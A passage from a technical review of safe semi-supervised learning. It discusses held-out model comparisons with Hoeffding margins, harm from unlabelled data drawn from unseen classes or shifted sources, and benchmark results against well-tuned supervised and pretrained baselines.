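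Shi and colleagues draw a new held-out half for each pass through the data to avoid losing half their labels. But after a few passes, the network has trained on most of the examples in each new held-out half, so its loss on them probably understates its loss on new data.

### The bound for new data

Guo and colleagues have a second theorem, about the true risk. Let R(α) be the risk of the classifier trained with weights from α, and let α* be the choice with the lowest risk. The theorem is meant to show that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

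R(α̂) ≤ R(α*) + [3λ + √(4d ln n + 8 ln(2/δ))]/√n.

Here n is the number of labels, d is the number of parameters in the weighting function, and λ limits how quickly the loss can change with α. (The published bound has the two risks swapped, which makes it true by definition.) If the weights can all be zero, the risk of α* is no higher than the baseline's, so the bound would limit how much worse than the baseline DS3L could be.

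In practice, this limit is too loose to provide any protection. Guo and colleagues say that d is usually in the hundreds. With d = 100, 2,400 labels and 95% confidence, the added term is at least 1.14, which is already more than the highest possible error rate of 1.

The proof also has a gap. It uses an inequality that assumes the classifier was chosen without using the labelled examples, but the inner training fits the classifier to them. If this step were valid, it would also hold with all the weights at zero, so an ordinary network that had memorised a few thousand labelled images would be almost as accurate on new images, which is often untrue. Computing the outer loss on labels that were not used to train the classifier would fix this step.

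Guo and colleagues conclude that DS3L converges faster than supervised deep learning, because their bound depends on the hundreds of parameters in the weighting function instead of the millions in the network. But the supervised bound measures the distance from the best network, while the DS3L bound measures the distance from the best choice of weights. Even with the best weights, DS3L still has to learn the network's millions of parameters from limited data, so it could be close to the best choice of weights and still have a high error rate.

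### Comparing two models on held-out labels

A simpler procedure gives a useful guarantee for new data. It sets aside n labelled examples and trains the baseline and a second model without them. It then keeps the baseline unless the second model beats it on those examples by a large enough margin. The second model can use any kind of extra data and needs no assumption about clusters, but the held-out examples must be a random sample of the population on which the model will be used.

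For each held-out example, let D be 1 if only the second model is right, −1 if only the baseline is right, and 0 otherwise. The average, D̄, is the observed gain in accuracy, and its expected value, Δ, is the true gain. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent values is likely to be from its expected value. For values between −1 and 1, it gives

P(D̄ − Δ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−nt²/2).

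Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives the margin:

t = √(2 ln(1/δ)/n).

If the second model is no better than the baseline, Δ is at most 0, so the observed gain reaches this margin with probability at most δ. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the margin is about 24 percentage points with 100 held-out labels, 8 points with 1,000 and 2.4 points with 10,000.

With few labels, this rule rejects many good models, but the chance of accepting a bad one stays below 5%. PPI++, by contrast, can do worse than the baseline with too few labels. The rule is safe because it requires strong evidence that the second model is better. If it instead accepted any model that didn't lose to the baseline by the margin, a model 20 points worse would usually pass with 100 labels.

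*Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018) used Hoeffding's inequality to show that measuring one model's error rate to within one point, with 95% confidence, takes nearly 20,000 labels. The differences between semi-supervised methods are often about one point or less. Comparing two models with a one-point margin takes about 60,000 labels, because the difference between their errors on each example can range from −1 to 1.

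### When the models rarely disagree

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the two models disagreeing on every example, but models trained on the same labels usually agree on most examples. A paired test uses this agreement by counting only the examples that exactly one model gets right. If the second model is no better than the baseline, the chance that it is the correct one on any of these examples is at most 50%.

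Suppose there are 50 such examples among 1,000. A fair coin lands heads at least 32 times in 50 tosses about 3% of the time, and at least 31 times about 6% of the time. The second model therefore passes at 95% confidence if it wins 32 to 18, a gain of 1.4 points. Hoeffding's inequality requires a gain of 8 points.

With 100 held-out labels, there would be only about five such examples, and the second model would have to do better than the first on all five. If its true gain were 2 points, it would pass less than 10% of the time with 100 labels and more than 80% of the time with 1,000.

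*Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* compared models trained with 1,000 labels from SVHN against the same reference model on ten separate sets of held-out images. With about 100 images per set, the results varied more between sets than between models, so comparing models on the same images was not enough to identify the better one reliably.

If someone can still provide new labels, we can compare two models with fewer labels by running both on fresh unlabelled examples and asking for labels on a random sample of the cases where they disagree. If the models disagree on 5% of examples, 50 labels chosen this way provide about as much evidence as 1,000 chosen at random from all the examples.

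### The cost of comparing many models

Testing many models increases the risk that a bad one passes by luck. If 20 useless models each have a 5% chance of passing and their results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. To keep the total risk at δ, we can divide δ by the number of models k, which raises the margin to √(2 ln(k/δ)/n).

| Held-out labels | Margin for 1 model | Margin for 20 models | Margin for 1,000 models |
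|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24 points | 35 points | 45 points |
| 1,000 | 8 points | 11 points | 14 points |
| 10,000 | 2.4 points | 3.5 points | 4.5 points |

The margin grows slowly with the number of models, but it is already large for one model. Another option is to use some of the held-out labels to choose the most promising model, then test only that model on the rest.

A setting that can take any value in a range has infinitely many candidates, so we cannot divide δ by their number. *Tuning Algorithmic and Architectural Hyperparameters in Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Learning with Provable Guarantees* (2025) develops theory for this case in methods that spread labels between similar examples.

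*Semi-Supervised Learning with Noisy Proxy Covariates* (2026) uses held-out labels to choose among a limited number of settings. To waste less information, it also trains on the features of the held-out examples, but not their labels. The guarantee then needs an extra assumption, because the held-out examples are no longer entirely new to the model.

The number of candidates matters more now that AI agents can write training programs. Li listed developing automated methods that remain safe as one of the field's open problems. In *AgentSSL*, Lin, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had agents write semi-supervised programs for six image datasets, using two different numbers of labels for each. The best agent-written program beat the best existing method in 8 of the 12 settings, but they used the test set to pick the best programs.

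Choosing programs with a small held-out set worked well on some datasets. On SUN397, a collection of photographs of places, the chosen program scored only 0.1 points below the best one. On images of diabetic eye disease, with 80 labels per class, it scored 47 points below. One possible reason is that Lin and colleagues gave every grade of disease the same number of labels, although most screening images show healthy eyes, so the held-out set was not a random sample of the images the program would be used on. Lin and colleagues warn that stronger agents may make the problem worse, because the gap between the best program and the chosen one can grow with the number of programs.

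### Using labels for checking or for training

Labels held out for checking can't be used for training. In Lin and colleagues' results, halving the number of labels reduced the accuracy of the best supervised model by 0.8 points on the eye images and by 15.3 points on a set of aerial photographs. On the other four datasets, accuracy fell by between 4 and 9 points.

Holding back labels for the test weakens the guarantee, because the second model is compared with a baseline trained on fewer labels than the user has. Suppose the second model beats that baseline by 5 points, but training the baseline on all the labels would have improved it by 7. The user ends up 2 points worse off than if they had done that. If the second model fails the test, the user can avoid this loss by retraining the baseline on all the labels. If it passes, retraining it on all the labels will probably improve it, but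 the guarantee covers only the version that passed.

Cross-validation trains several times, holding out a different part of the labelled data each time, so that every label is used for both training and checking. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* notes that this multiplies the computation needed and may still leave too much random variation. The results from different rounds also aren't independent, so the margins above don't apply to their average.

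*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) presents CODA, a method that aims to identify the best model with fewer labels. CODA first estimates each model's accuracy on each class from its agreement with the other models. It then selects the example whose label should most reduce the uncertainty about which model is best, updates its estimates with that label, and repeats. In tests on 26 tasks, it found a model within one point of the best with fewer than 25 labels more than half the time, and with fewer than 100 labels more than 80% of the time.

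On four of the tasks, CODA had a larger total shortfall than random sampling over the first 100 labels. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, its shortfall was six times that of random sampling. One class was more common than the other in CoLA, and CODA eventually chose a model that gave every sentence the same label.

Lin and colleagues compared training on half the labels and using the other half to choose a program with training on all the labels and choosing without any. *Revisiting semi-supervised learning in the era of foundation models* (2025) recommends choosing without labels because people with few labels often can't spare any for checking. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from using half the labels to choose the program.

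| Dataset | Random sampling | CODA |
|---|---|---|
| Textures (DTD) | −4.7 | −2.5 |
| Places (SUN397) | −0.8 | −2.1 |
| Aerial photographs (RESISC45) | −3.5 | −0.9 |
| Eye disease (Retinopathy) | +26.1 | +21.2 |
| Counting objects (CLEVR) | −5.8 | −29.1 |
| Driving scenes (KITTI) | +10.0 | +14.6 |

Checking with labels greatly improved accuracy on the two datasets where choosing without labels worked badly, but reduced it on the other four. Random sampling gained 3.6 points on average and CODA gained 0.2, a difference due mainly to CODA's large loss on CLEVR. Users can't know in advance which kind of dataset they have, but the gains from random sampling were much larger than the losses.

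None of these selection methods is safe on its own, because each picks the model that looks best even if its lead over the baseline is due to chance. For random sampling, adding the baseline to the candidates and requiring other models to beat it by a margin would solve this. Setting the margin is harder for CODA, because it chooses unrepresentative examples by design and the simple margins don't apply.

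A model can also pass a test of average accuracy while being less accurate than the baseline on a rare class. Protecting each class requires a separate comparison with enough held-out examples of that class. With 100 examples per class, accuracy must rise by at least 24 percentage points in every class before Hoeffding's inequality gives the user 95% confidence that no class is worse off.

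## What happens when unlabelled data come from other classes or sources

Unlabelled data can easily differ from labelled data. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* gives the example of someone who has a few photographs of each of ten people and wants a program that tells them apart. To get more data, they collect many faces from the internet, almost none of which belong to the ten. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Semi-Supervised Learning in Open Environments*, divide such differences into three kinds. The unlabelled data may contain unseen classes, like the strangers' faces. They may have changed features, as when the labelled photographs are in colour and some unlabelled ones are greyscale. Or they may have a shifted distribution, where the classes and features are the same but the examples are of a different kind, such as cartoons instead of photographs.

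In each case the user still wants good predictions on examples like the labelled ones. Guo, Zhou and Li (2022) point out in *Robust Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* that this goal distinguishes the problem from domain adaptation.

### Which guarantees survive

Unseen classes undermine three of the four approaches to safety. For example, the unlabelled data for a classifier of cats and dogs might include lorries. Every candidate labelling in S4VM labels each lorry as a cat or a dog. S4VM counts a changed prediction on a lorry as a gain if the new prediction matches the candidate. With λ = 3, thirty such gains can offset ten losses on animals. S4VM can therefore lower accuracy on cats and dogs even if one candidate labels every animal correctly. SAFEW has the same weakness, because its loss also covers all the unlabelled examples.

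If the unlabelled data are all lorries, the Delft guarantee still holds for any cat-or-dog labels we give them, but it no longer protects the user. The baseline already has the lowest possible loss on the labelled data, so any improvement in the total loss must come from the unlabelled data. The method therefore ends up with a lower loss on the lorries but a higher loss on the labelled cats and dogs.

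DeSSL and PPI++ need the labelled examples to be a random sample of the whole pool. If a hospital's labelled records come from one ward but its unlabelled records include another ward's patients, the correction these methods make can add an error that more records won't remove.

The held-out comparison is unaffected, because it doesn't depend on where the unlabelled data came from.

Changed features cause similar problems and can also create false clusters. For example, people often replace a missing measurement with the average, which creates a cluster of examples at that value. A method that looks for sparse regions in which to place its decision boundary may then avoid this false cluster. Changed features are at least easy to detect without labels, as when a photograph is grey instead of colour. The user can discard such examples but loses any information they contained.

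S4VM's theorem can still apply when the distribution shifts, because it concerns the unlabelled points supplied in training. If those points are cartoons, the guarantee covers an archivist who wants to sort them, provided the true labelling is among the candidates, but not someone who wants to classify photographs. A shift in class proportions can exclude the true labelling, because S4VM's balance constraint keeps each candidate's proportions close to those of the labelled data. For example, if half the labelled examples are positive but only a fifth of the unlabelled ones are, no candidate can be correct.

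### The 2018 experiment

*Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* tested how unlabelled images from unseen classes affect a model that classifies the six animal classes of CIFAR-10, with 400 labels per class. The unlabelled images always came from four classes, and the number of these that were among the six animal classes varied from four to none, one class at a time. It repeated each test five times.

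Some methods made more errors than the supervised baseline. The researchers called this surprising and concluded that paying for more labels may be better than collecting unrelated unlabelled data. However, they had not retuned the methods for the new data and acknowledged that doing so might narrow the gap.

The design also changed two things at once, because each unseen class replaced a known one, leaving the network with more irrelevant images and fewer relevant ones. He, Dong and colleagues (2025) make this objection to later tests, including those of DS3L, in *Re-Evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model*. The objection applies to the slope of the curve, but it doesn't explain why a method would fall below the baseline, since the baseline uses no unlabelled images.

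### Adding unseen classes without removing known ones

He and colleagues kept the relevant unlabelled images fixed and added growing numbers of images from unseen classes. They used five known classes and 100 labels on CIFAR-10, and 1,000 labels on CIFAR-100, and averaged three runs at each level. The table shows the accuracy of some of the methods with none of the unseen-class images and with all the available ones. The last four methods were designed for mismatched data.

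| Method | CIFAR-10, none added | CIFAR-10, all added | CIFAR-100, none added | CIFAR-100, all added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 61.7% | 61.7% | 42.2% | 42.2% |
| FixMatch | 61.2% | 36.5% | 44.1% | 17.6% |
| FlexMatch | 77.0% | 63.8% | 44.3% | 31.7% |
| UASD | 61.8% | 61.8% | 41.5% | 41.1% |
| MTCF | 77.2% | 69.2% | 24.8% | 22.2% |
| OpenMatch | 71.3% | 47.3% | 36.7% | 29.2% |
| Fix-A-Step | 66.2% | 50.9% | 44.8% | 24.1% |

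With all the unseen-class images added, six of the 15 methods scored below the baseline on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, all 14 methods with published results scored below it, though several were within about a point. Adding images from unseen classes therefore did harm even when the relevant data stayed the same.

Unlabelled images from other classes didn't always reduce accuracy. Adding images from one unseen class raised FixMatch's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 61.2% to 71.0%, but adding images from a different unseen class lowered it to 50.4%. For most methods, images from other CIFAR-10 classes did less damage than handwritten digits from MNIST.

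Stable accuracy is a poor measure of safety. UASD's accuracy hardly changed as unseen classes were added, but it also hardly differed from the baseline's, so UASD gained almost nothing from the unlabelled data. MTCF did worse on CIFAR-100, where its accuracy was at least 17 points below the baseline throughout. He and colleagues count it as relatively robust because its accuracy fell only slightly as unseen classes were added.

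### Measuring robustness to all three differences

Jia, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms in Open Environments*, built the benchmark that the 2024 review recommends. They trained each method at six levels of mismatch t, from 0 to 1, and plotted its accuracy, Acc(t). They then summarised the curve in several ways, including

- the average accuracy, ∫ Acc(t) dt
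- the worst-case accuracy, min Acc(t)
- the amount of variation, ∫ |Acc′(t)| dt, which counts both rises and falls.

Under one definition, a method is robust in the worst case if |Acc(0) − min Acc(t)| is small. This compares the method's lowest accuracy with its own accuracy on matched data, so a method that ignored the unlabelled data would be perfectly robust. Guo, Zhou and Li had earlier proposed a stricter definition, in which the drop must be smaller than the method's advantage over the baseline on good data. A method that starts ten points ahead of the baseline and loses eight passes, because it is still two points ahead. But their formula uses the absolute value of that advantage, so a method that starts ten points behind could lose another eight and still pass.

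Jia and colleagues do report the baseline's accuracy, and the table shows how many deep learning methods had a worst-case accuracy below it.

| Difference | Data | Baseline accuracy | Methods below the baseline at their worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen classes | CIFAR-10 | 64.3% | 9 of 14 |
| Unseen classes | News articles | 96.1% | 8 of 9 |
| Changed features | CIFAR-10, with greyscale images | 47.3% | 11 of 14 |
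| Changed features | News articles, with some cut short | 84.4% | 4 of 9 |
| Shifted distribution | Photographs from two collections | 90.9% | 14 of 14 |
| Shifted distribution | Film and product reviews | 57.1% | 9 of 9 |

These counts overstate the harm from mismatch. The lowest of six noisy results will often be below the baseline by chance, and on the photographs two methods fell only 0.2 points below it. On the reviews, four of the nine methods scored lowest with no mismatch. Simple pseudo-labelling scored 54.5% on matched reviews but averaged 63.4% across the curve, so data from the other source helped it.

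Other losses were too large to be noise. With greyscale images, SoftMatch, which gives uncertain pseudo-labels less weight, fell from 66.1% to 45.3%, and MTCF fell from 62.5% to 31.6%. MTCF had the best worst-case result of all the methods with unseen classes, at 68.1%, so protection against one kind of difference evidently doesn't carry over to another.

Among the older methods, an ensemble called Assemble was the most stable. On a tabular dataset of letter shapes with a shifted distribution, its accuracy stayed between 64.1% and about 64.6%, compared with 64.3% for the baseline. This slightly supports combining several models, but Assemble gained almost nothing and doesn't make a maximin choice. Neither benchmark included S4VM, SAFEW, the Delft methods or DeSSL, so these results don't show how much those methods lose in practice under mismatch.

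### Looking for damage that accuracy doesn't show

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *C-Score*, argue that accuracy can look stable while training is going wrong. C-Score is a set of measurements taken during training. They include how uncertain the predictions on unlabelled images are, how far those images drift from labelled ones of the same predicted class, and whether the labelled and unlabelled losses push the network in compatible directions. The measurement that responded most clearly was the class concentration index,

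CCI = Σ p̄_c log(K p̄_c),

where K is the number of classes and p̄_c is the average probability that the network gives class c across a batch of unlabelled images. The index is 0 if the predictions are spread evenly and rises as they pile up in a few classes.

The main experiment used CIFAR-10 with 40 labels and 50,000 relevant unlabelled images. Chen, Fu and colleagues added images from six other sources, filling half the pool when enough were available, and repeated each test five times. Images similar to those in CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy the most. With half the pool from CIFAR-100, FixMatch fell from 71.3% to 62.5% and FlexMatch from 79.2% to 64.3%. With half from SVHN, a set of house-number images, FixMatch fell only to 70.5%, but its CCI rose from 0.14 to 0.55.

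The CCI can rise this far without any extra mistakes on the CIFAR-10 images, so the rise may not be the hidden degradation they take it to be. Suppose the network spreads those images evenly over the ten classes and puts every house number in one class. That class then gets 55% of the predictions and each of the others gets 5%, which gives a CCI of 0.63.

The timing of the measurements adds to the difficulty, because the accuracies are the best that each network reached on the test set at any point in training, while the CCI values are averages over the last ten epochs (training passes). A network that peaked early and then deteriorated would look stable by its reported accuracy and damaged by its CCI, even if its final accuracy had also fallen.

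The study has no supervised baseline. It compares each method with itself on clean unlabelled data, so it can't show whether any of them became unsafe. Its version of DS3L fell from 72.5% to 61.6% with CIFAR-100 images. That version weights images by their similarity to the centre of each class, whereas the original learns its weights from the labelled loss, so the result is weak evidence about the original.

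### Detecting and discarding unseen classes

The most direct defence is to find and remove images from unseen classes. OpenMatch, for example, trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each known class and uses these to reject images that seem to belong to none.

Even a good detector can leave many irrelevant images in the pool. Suppose a pool has 2,000 relevant images and 8,000 irrelevant ones, and the detector removes 90% of the irrelevant images but also 10% of the relevant ones. It keeps 1,800 relevant and 800 irrelevant images, so 31% of the remaining pool is irrelevant.

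Detectors of unseen classes usually do worse when labels are scarce, because the network has to learn what the known classes look like from the same few labels. *CaliMatch* (2025) identifies another cause of failure as overconfidence, which leads the network to accept images from unseen classes as familiar. The paper's method calibrates both the classifier and the detector so that their confidence matches how often they are right. *Hub for Outliers, Spokes for Inliers* (2026) adds that detection methods generally assume that classes are equally common and do poorly when the unlabelled data are imbalanced.

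Li, Qi and colleagues (2023) found in *IOMatch* that, with very few labels, removing suspected outliers could reduce accuracy more than leaving them in. An outlier detector tends to reject unusual examples of known classes, which are often the most useful for training. IOMatch keeps the suspected outliers and trains on them as one extra class.

*USE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a simpler filter before semi-supervised training begins. It trains a model on the labelled data and measures the model's uncertainty about each unlabelled example by the entropy of its predictions. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and highest when it assigns every class the same probability. If the entropy values were spread evenly over that range, their density would be constant. USE sets its threshold where the actual density first drops below that constant and discards all examples with higher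 entropy.

On CIFAR-100 with 200 labels, the supervised baseline scored 64.7%. Chen, Liu and colleagues tested six semi-supervised methods with two sources of irrelevant images, at six levels of contamination from 0% to 80%. Without the filter, 19 of the 72 results were below the baseline, and none were once it was applied. Of those 19, a MixMatch result improved most, rising from 49.1% to 65.4% with house numbers making up 80% of the unlabelled pool.

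This is the best evidence here that a filter can prevent harm, but the filter did not always work. In the same setting, it lowered FixMatch's accuracy from 69.6% to 66.2%, perhaps because FixMatch already leaves out images on which its confidence is low. On restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, pseudo-labelling with the filter was still up to 0.6 points below the baseline.

### Teacher-student methods

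In a teacher-student method, one network assesses the unlabelled data and another learns from the results. *SAFER-STUDENT for Safe Deep Semi-Supervised Learning With Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data* (He, Han and colleagues, 2023) uses the teacher to separate known classes from unseen ones, and the student learns from both groups. For images that the teacher assigns to known classes, a weighted loss is meant to counter confirmation bias. For the others, a second loss calibrates the student's confidence using an "energy" score computed from its outputs.

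This design uses more of the data than discarding does, but the student depends on the teacher's predictions. If the teacher misclassifies an unusual dog as an unseen class, the student may learn to be less confident about dogs. He, Han and colleagues report that Safer-Student clearly outperforms state-of-the-art rival methods, but this doesn't show that it never performs worse than the supervised baseline.

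In *Geometric Gradient Rectification for Safe Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026) compared its predecessor, Safe-Student, with that baseline. They used six known and four unseen classes from CIFAR-10, and 20 known and ten unseen classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and averaged the results over three runs.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 5 labels per class | CIFAR-10, 25 labels per class | ImageNet, 1% labelled | ImageNet, 5% labelled |
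|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 26.7% | 38.3% | 31.9% | 56.1% |
| OpenMatch | 47.3% | 64.7% | 58.6% | 86.7% |
| Safe-Student | 50.2% | 82.3% | 71.5% | 88.4% |
| FixMatch | 83.7% | 93.5% | 73.9% | 88.8% |
| IOMatch | 89.9% | 93.6% | 85.2% | 90.3% |

All four methods beat the baseline easily, but FixMatch, which has no special mechanism for handling unseen classes, did better than both OpenMatch and Safe-Student in every column. The comparison leaves out some likely failures because Chen, Shao and colleagues excluded older methods that often do worse than training on labelled data alone when the unlabelled data are contaminated.

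These results are hard to reconcile with those of He and colleagues, where FixMatch scored only 61.2% on five CIFAR-10 classes with 100 labels and no unseen-class images. Here it scored 90.7% on six classes with 60 labels and a contaminated unlabelled pool. The networks and software differed, and FixMatch may have been trained badly in the older benchmark. The baseline, however, was higher in He and colleagues' study, at 61.7% with 100 labels, than here, at 38.3% with 150. Whether a method counts as safe can therefore depend more on its training and the baseline than on the unseen classes.

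Another way to use unfamiliar examples is to give them less specific labels. Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification*, train a student model with labels from a hierarchy of categories, so an unknown species of bird can still be labelled as a bird. On a collection of wildlife photographs, their method matched a fully supervised version with only 20 labels per class. The method requires a hierarchy that covers the unseen classes, which is reasonable for wildlife but not for a pool of arbitrary images.

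### Reducing the influence of suspect examples

Instead of accepting or rejecting an example outright, a method can reduce its influence, as DS3L does with its weights. Chen, Shao and colleagues change the direction of the update instead. Let g be the gradient of the labelled loss and u the gradient of the unlabelled loss. If the two conflict, so that g·u is negative, their method replaces u with

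u − (g·u / ‖g‖²) g.

This removes the part of u that works against the labelled data and keeps the rest. If g is (2, 1) and u is (−1, 1), the new gradient is (−0.6, 1.2), which is perpendicular to g. Adding the method to IOMatch raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 with five labels per class from 89.9% to 91.9%. This difference is not much larger than the variation between runs.

Gradient measurements suggest that mislabelled images from known classes may be a greater danger than images from unseen classes. Gradients from unseen-class images were mostly at right angles to the direction that correct labels would give, so they acted like random noise. Difficult images from known classes, once mislabelled, more often pushed the network in the wrong direction, and even a perfect detector of unseen classes would not prevent this.

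The method's corrected update provably lowers the labelled loss if the step is small enough and the other parts of the network stay fixed. This guarantee covers only one step and, like DS3L's safety theorem, only the loss on training examples. Fix-A-Step makes a similar check, dropping the unlabelled loss when the gradients conflict, but it still performed well below the baseline in the tests by He and colleagues.

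### What would show that a defence works

None of these defences guarantees that a model will do at least as well as the baseline on new examples. Jia and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error, with separate terms for differences in classes, features and distribution. Giving mismatched examples less weight shrinks those terms. But reducing the upper limit doesn't necessarily reduce the error, and calculating the terms requires the true labels of the unlabelled data. The 2024 review lists when mismatched data help or hurt as an open question. A user with enough labels can still get a guarantee by applying the held-out comparison to the finished model.

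Developers could provide much better evidence without a new theorem. In a convincing test, they would keep the relevant unlabelled data fixed, add both similar and dissimilar data, and combine the three kinds of difference, which often occur together. They would choose settings and stopping points without using test labels, and report accuracy for each class alongside that of a baseline tuned with equal care.

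It would also need many more runs, each with a fresh labelled sample. If a method harms the model in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Most of the averages above come from three runs. Even if none of the three showed harm, the method could still do harm in up to 63% of runs, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a harm rate above 5% at the same confidence takes 59 runs without harm, and the result would apply only to the dataset and kind of mismatch tested.

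## Whether the gains survive a well-tuned baseline

A method that never does worse than its baseline protects users only if they would otherwise have used that baseline. ICLS looked safe compared with least squares, for example, but an ordinary support vector machine made fewer errors on average without any unlabelled data. Several studies have found that the apparent benefit of extra data shrinks or disappears when researchers train the baseline more carefully.

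### How much tuning the baseline can gain

In 2018, *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* tuned the supervised baseline as much as the semi-supervised methods, with 1,000 trials for each and the same network for all. One method, the Π-model, trains a network to give the same answer when random noise changes the image or the network. An earlier study reported that the Π-model cut the error rate on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels from 34.85% to 12.36%. With equal tuning, it cut the error rate from 20.26% to 16.37%. The gain fell from 22 percentage points to 4, mostly because the baseline was better, although the two studies also used different networks.

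This matters for safety because a method with a 25% error rate would be safe compared with the earlier baseline but harmful compared with the later one.

The 2018 study tried two other ways to do without unlabelled data. One was a larger network with stronger protection against overfitting. The other was transfer learning, in which a network trains first on a large labelled dataset for another task, here ImageNet, and then on the few labels for the target task.

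| Training | CIFAR-10 error, 4,000 labels | SVHN error, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 20.26% | 12.83% |
| Pseudo-labels | 17.78% | 7.62% |
| Best semi-supervised method | 13.13% | 5.35% |
| Larger network, labels only | 13.4% | – |
| Transfer from ImageNet | 12.09% | no convincing result |
| Transfer, without similar ImageNet classes | 12.91% | – |

The larger network isn't a fair comparison, since the semi-supervised methods could have used it too. Transfer learning is a more practical alternative, and it did slightly better than every semi-supervised method on CIFAR-10 even though the researchers hadn't tuned it. But it failed on SVHN, whose house numbers look little like ImageNet photographs. Unlabelled data more than halved the error there.

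These results are now mainly of historical interest. In later experiments by Schmutz and colleagues, FixMatch made about a third as many errors on CIFAR-10 as the baseline, so unlabelled data can still bring a large gain for networks trained from scratch.

### Training on the labels kept for checking

The 2018 study followed common practice in tuning its methods on a large validation set. For SVHN, the validation set had about 7,000 labelled images, seven times as many as the training set. In practice, someone with that many labels would use most of them for training.

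In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) made the same objection to work on noisy labels. They used eight English-language datasets to test five ways of training RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on weak labels from hand-written rules. For example, a rule might mark a film review as positive if it contains the word "beautiful". Guo and Li had compared SAFEW with a model trained on the correct labels, but developers of these newer methods used correct labels for other purposes, such as choosing settings and deciding when to stop training.

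Without any correct labels, none of the five methods did appreciably better than the rules themselves. With the full validation sets, all five beat the rules, but simply training RoBERTa on the validation labels did even better in almost every case.

Zhu and colleagues then reduced the number of correct labels. COSINE, one of the best noisy-label methods, beat training on the correct labels alone when there were fewer than five per class. Training on the correct labels alone usually caught up once there were 10 to 20 per class. For finding names of people and places in text, it needed 50 labelled sentences to catch up on one dataset and 400 on another, which is only 0.3% of the number of weakly labelled sentences.

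A method can also use the correct labels twice, first to choose settings and then for a final round of training. The final round helped most methods. It helped the simplest one, ordinary training on the weak labels, the most, and that method then matched or beat the more elaborate ones. L2R, which learns weights for its training examples from the correct labels much as DS3L does, gained less from the final round and lost accuracy on two datasets. With 50 correct labels per class, the weak labels added less than 1% on six of the eight datasets, even with the final round.

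### Pretrained image models

Most current image classifiers start from a model already trained on millions of images, which makes the baseline much stronger. *Revisiting semi-supervised learning in the era of foundation models* tested whether unlabelled data still help such models, using CLIP, which learned from images and their captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone.

The test covered the six image datasets that Lin and colleagues also used, with two label counts for each, ranging from one to 80 labels per class. In each of these 12 settings, the researchers compared labels-only training with four semi-supervised methods: FixMatch, SoftMatch, FlexMatch and FineSSL. FlexMatch adjusts FixMatch's confidence threshold for each class. Gan and Wei (2024) designed FineSSL in *Erasing the Bias* to correct biases in pretrained models.

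Each method either updated the whole model or used LoRA or AdaptFormer, which train a small number of added parameters and leave the original ones fixed. Training only the added parameters often works better with few labels, because it preserves more of what the model has learned.

To tune without labels, the researchers trained a model with each combination of settings and scored it on held-out unlabelled images by seven criteria, several of which measure how well the model's predictions match clusters in its internal representation of the images. They chose the combination with the best average rank across the criteria. Its accuracy was on average 2.6 points below that of the best combination, compared with 8.9 points for a random choice. Three of the criteria, each used alone, did almost as well, at 2.8 points.

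The table shows average accuracy over the 12 settings in the March 2025 version of the study.

| Model and update | Labels only | FixMatch | FlexMatch | SoftMatch | FineSSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, whole model | 47.4% | 43.7% | 45.2% | 46.3% | 19.5% |
| CLIP, LoRA | 55.7% | 53.7% | 56.2% | 59.7% | 53.9% |
| CLIP, AdaptFormer | 55.5% | 53.7% | 53.9% | 56.3% | 51.6% |
| DINOv2, whole model | 43.5% | 38.3% | 37.5% | 40.1% | 23.9% |
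| DINOv2, LoRA | 56.0% | 47.6% | 48.6% | 50.2% | 49.8% |
| DINOv2, AdaptFormer | 51.6% | 47.7% | 47.8% | 48.5% | 46.8% |

Labels-only training had the highest average in four of the six rows. According to the abstract of the published version, partial updates with labels alone "often" outperform traditional semi-supervised methods.

The averages don't show how much the results vary between datasets. In the 192 comparisons that can be made from the appendix's LoRA and AdaptFormer results, the semi-supervised method was less accurate than its baseline 110 times. On KITTI, where the task is to judge distances in driving scenes, it was less accurate in 31 of 32. The worst case was SoftMatch with DINOv2 and LoRA, which scored 27.9% with ten labels per class, compared with 71.7% for the baseline. But on aerial photographs with two labels per class, all 16 semi-supervised results were better than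 the baseline. FineSSL raised accuracy there from 63.1% to 87.4% with DINOv2 and LoRA.

With LoRA, the researchers tuned the baseline over 24 combinations of settings, but each semi-supervised method over only three learning rates. When they fixed the size of the LoRA modules, the baseline's score on KITTI fell from 71.7% to 54.0%. It was still 26 points ahead of SoftMatch, but unequal tuning accounts for a good part of the original gap.

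The baseline still leads when the best settings for every method are picked on the test set, so the label-free criteria don't explain its lead. With those settings, labels-only training with DINOv2 and LoRA averages 58.3%, and the best semi-supervised method averages 53.9%.

Starting SoftMatch from the trained baseline didn't make it safe either. On three datasets where the baseline had been well ahead, the researchers first trained DINOv2 on the labelled data and then continued training with SoftMatch. Accuracy fell from 68.4% to 63.5% on textures, from 44.9% to 43.9% on eye disease and from 54.0% to 50.1% on KITTI.

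### Pseudo-labels from several fine-tuned models

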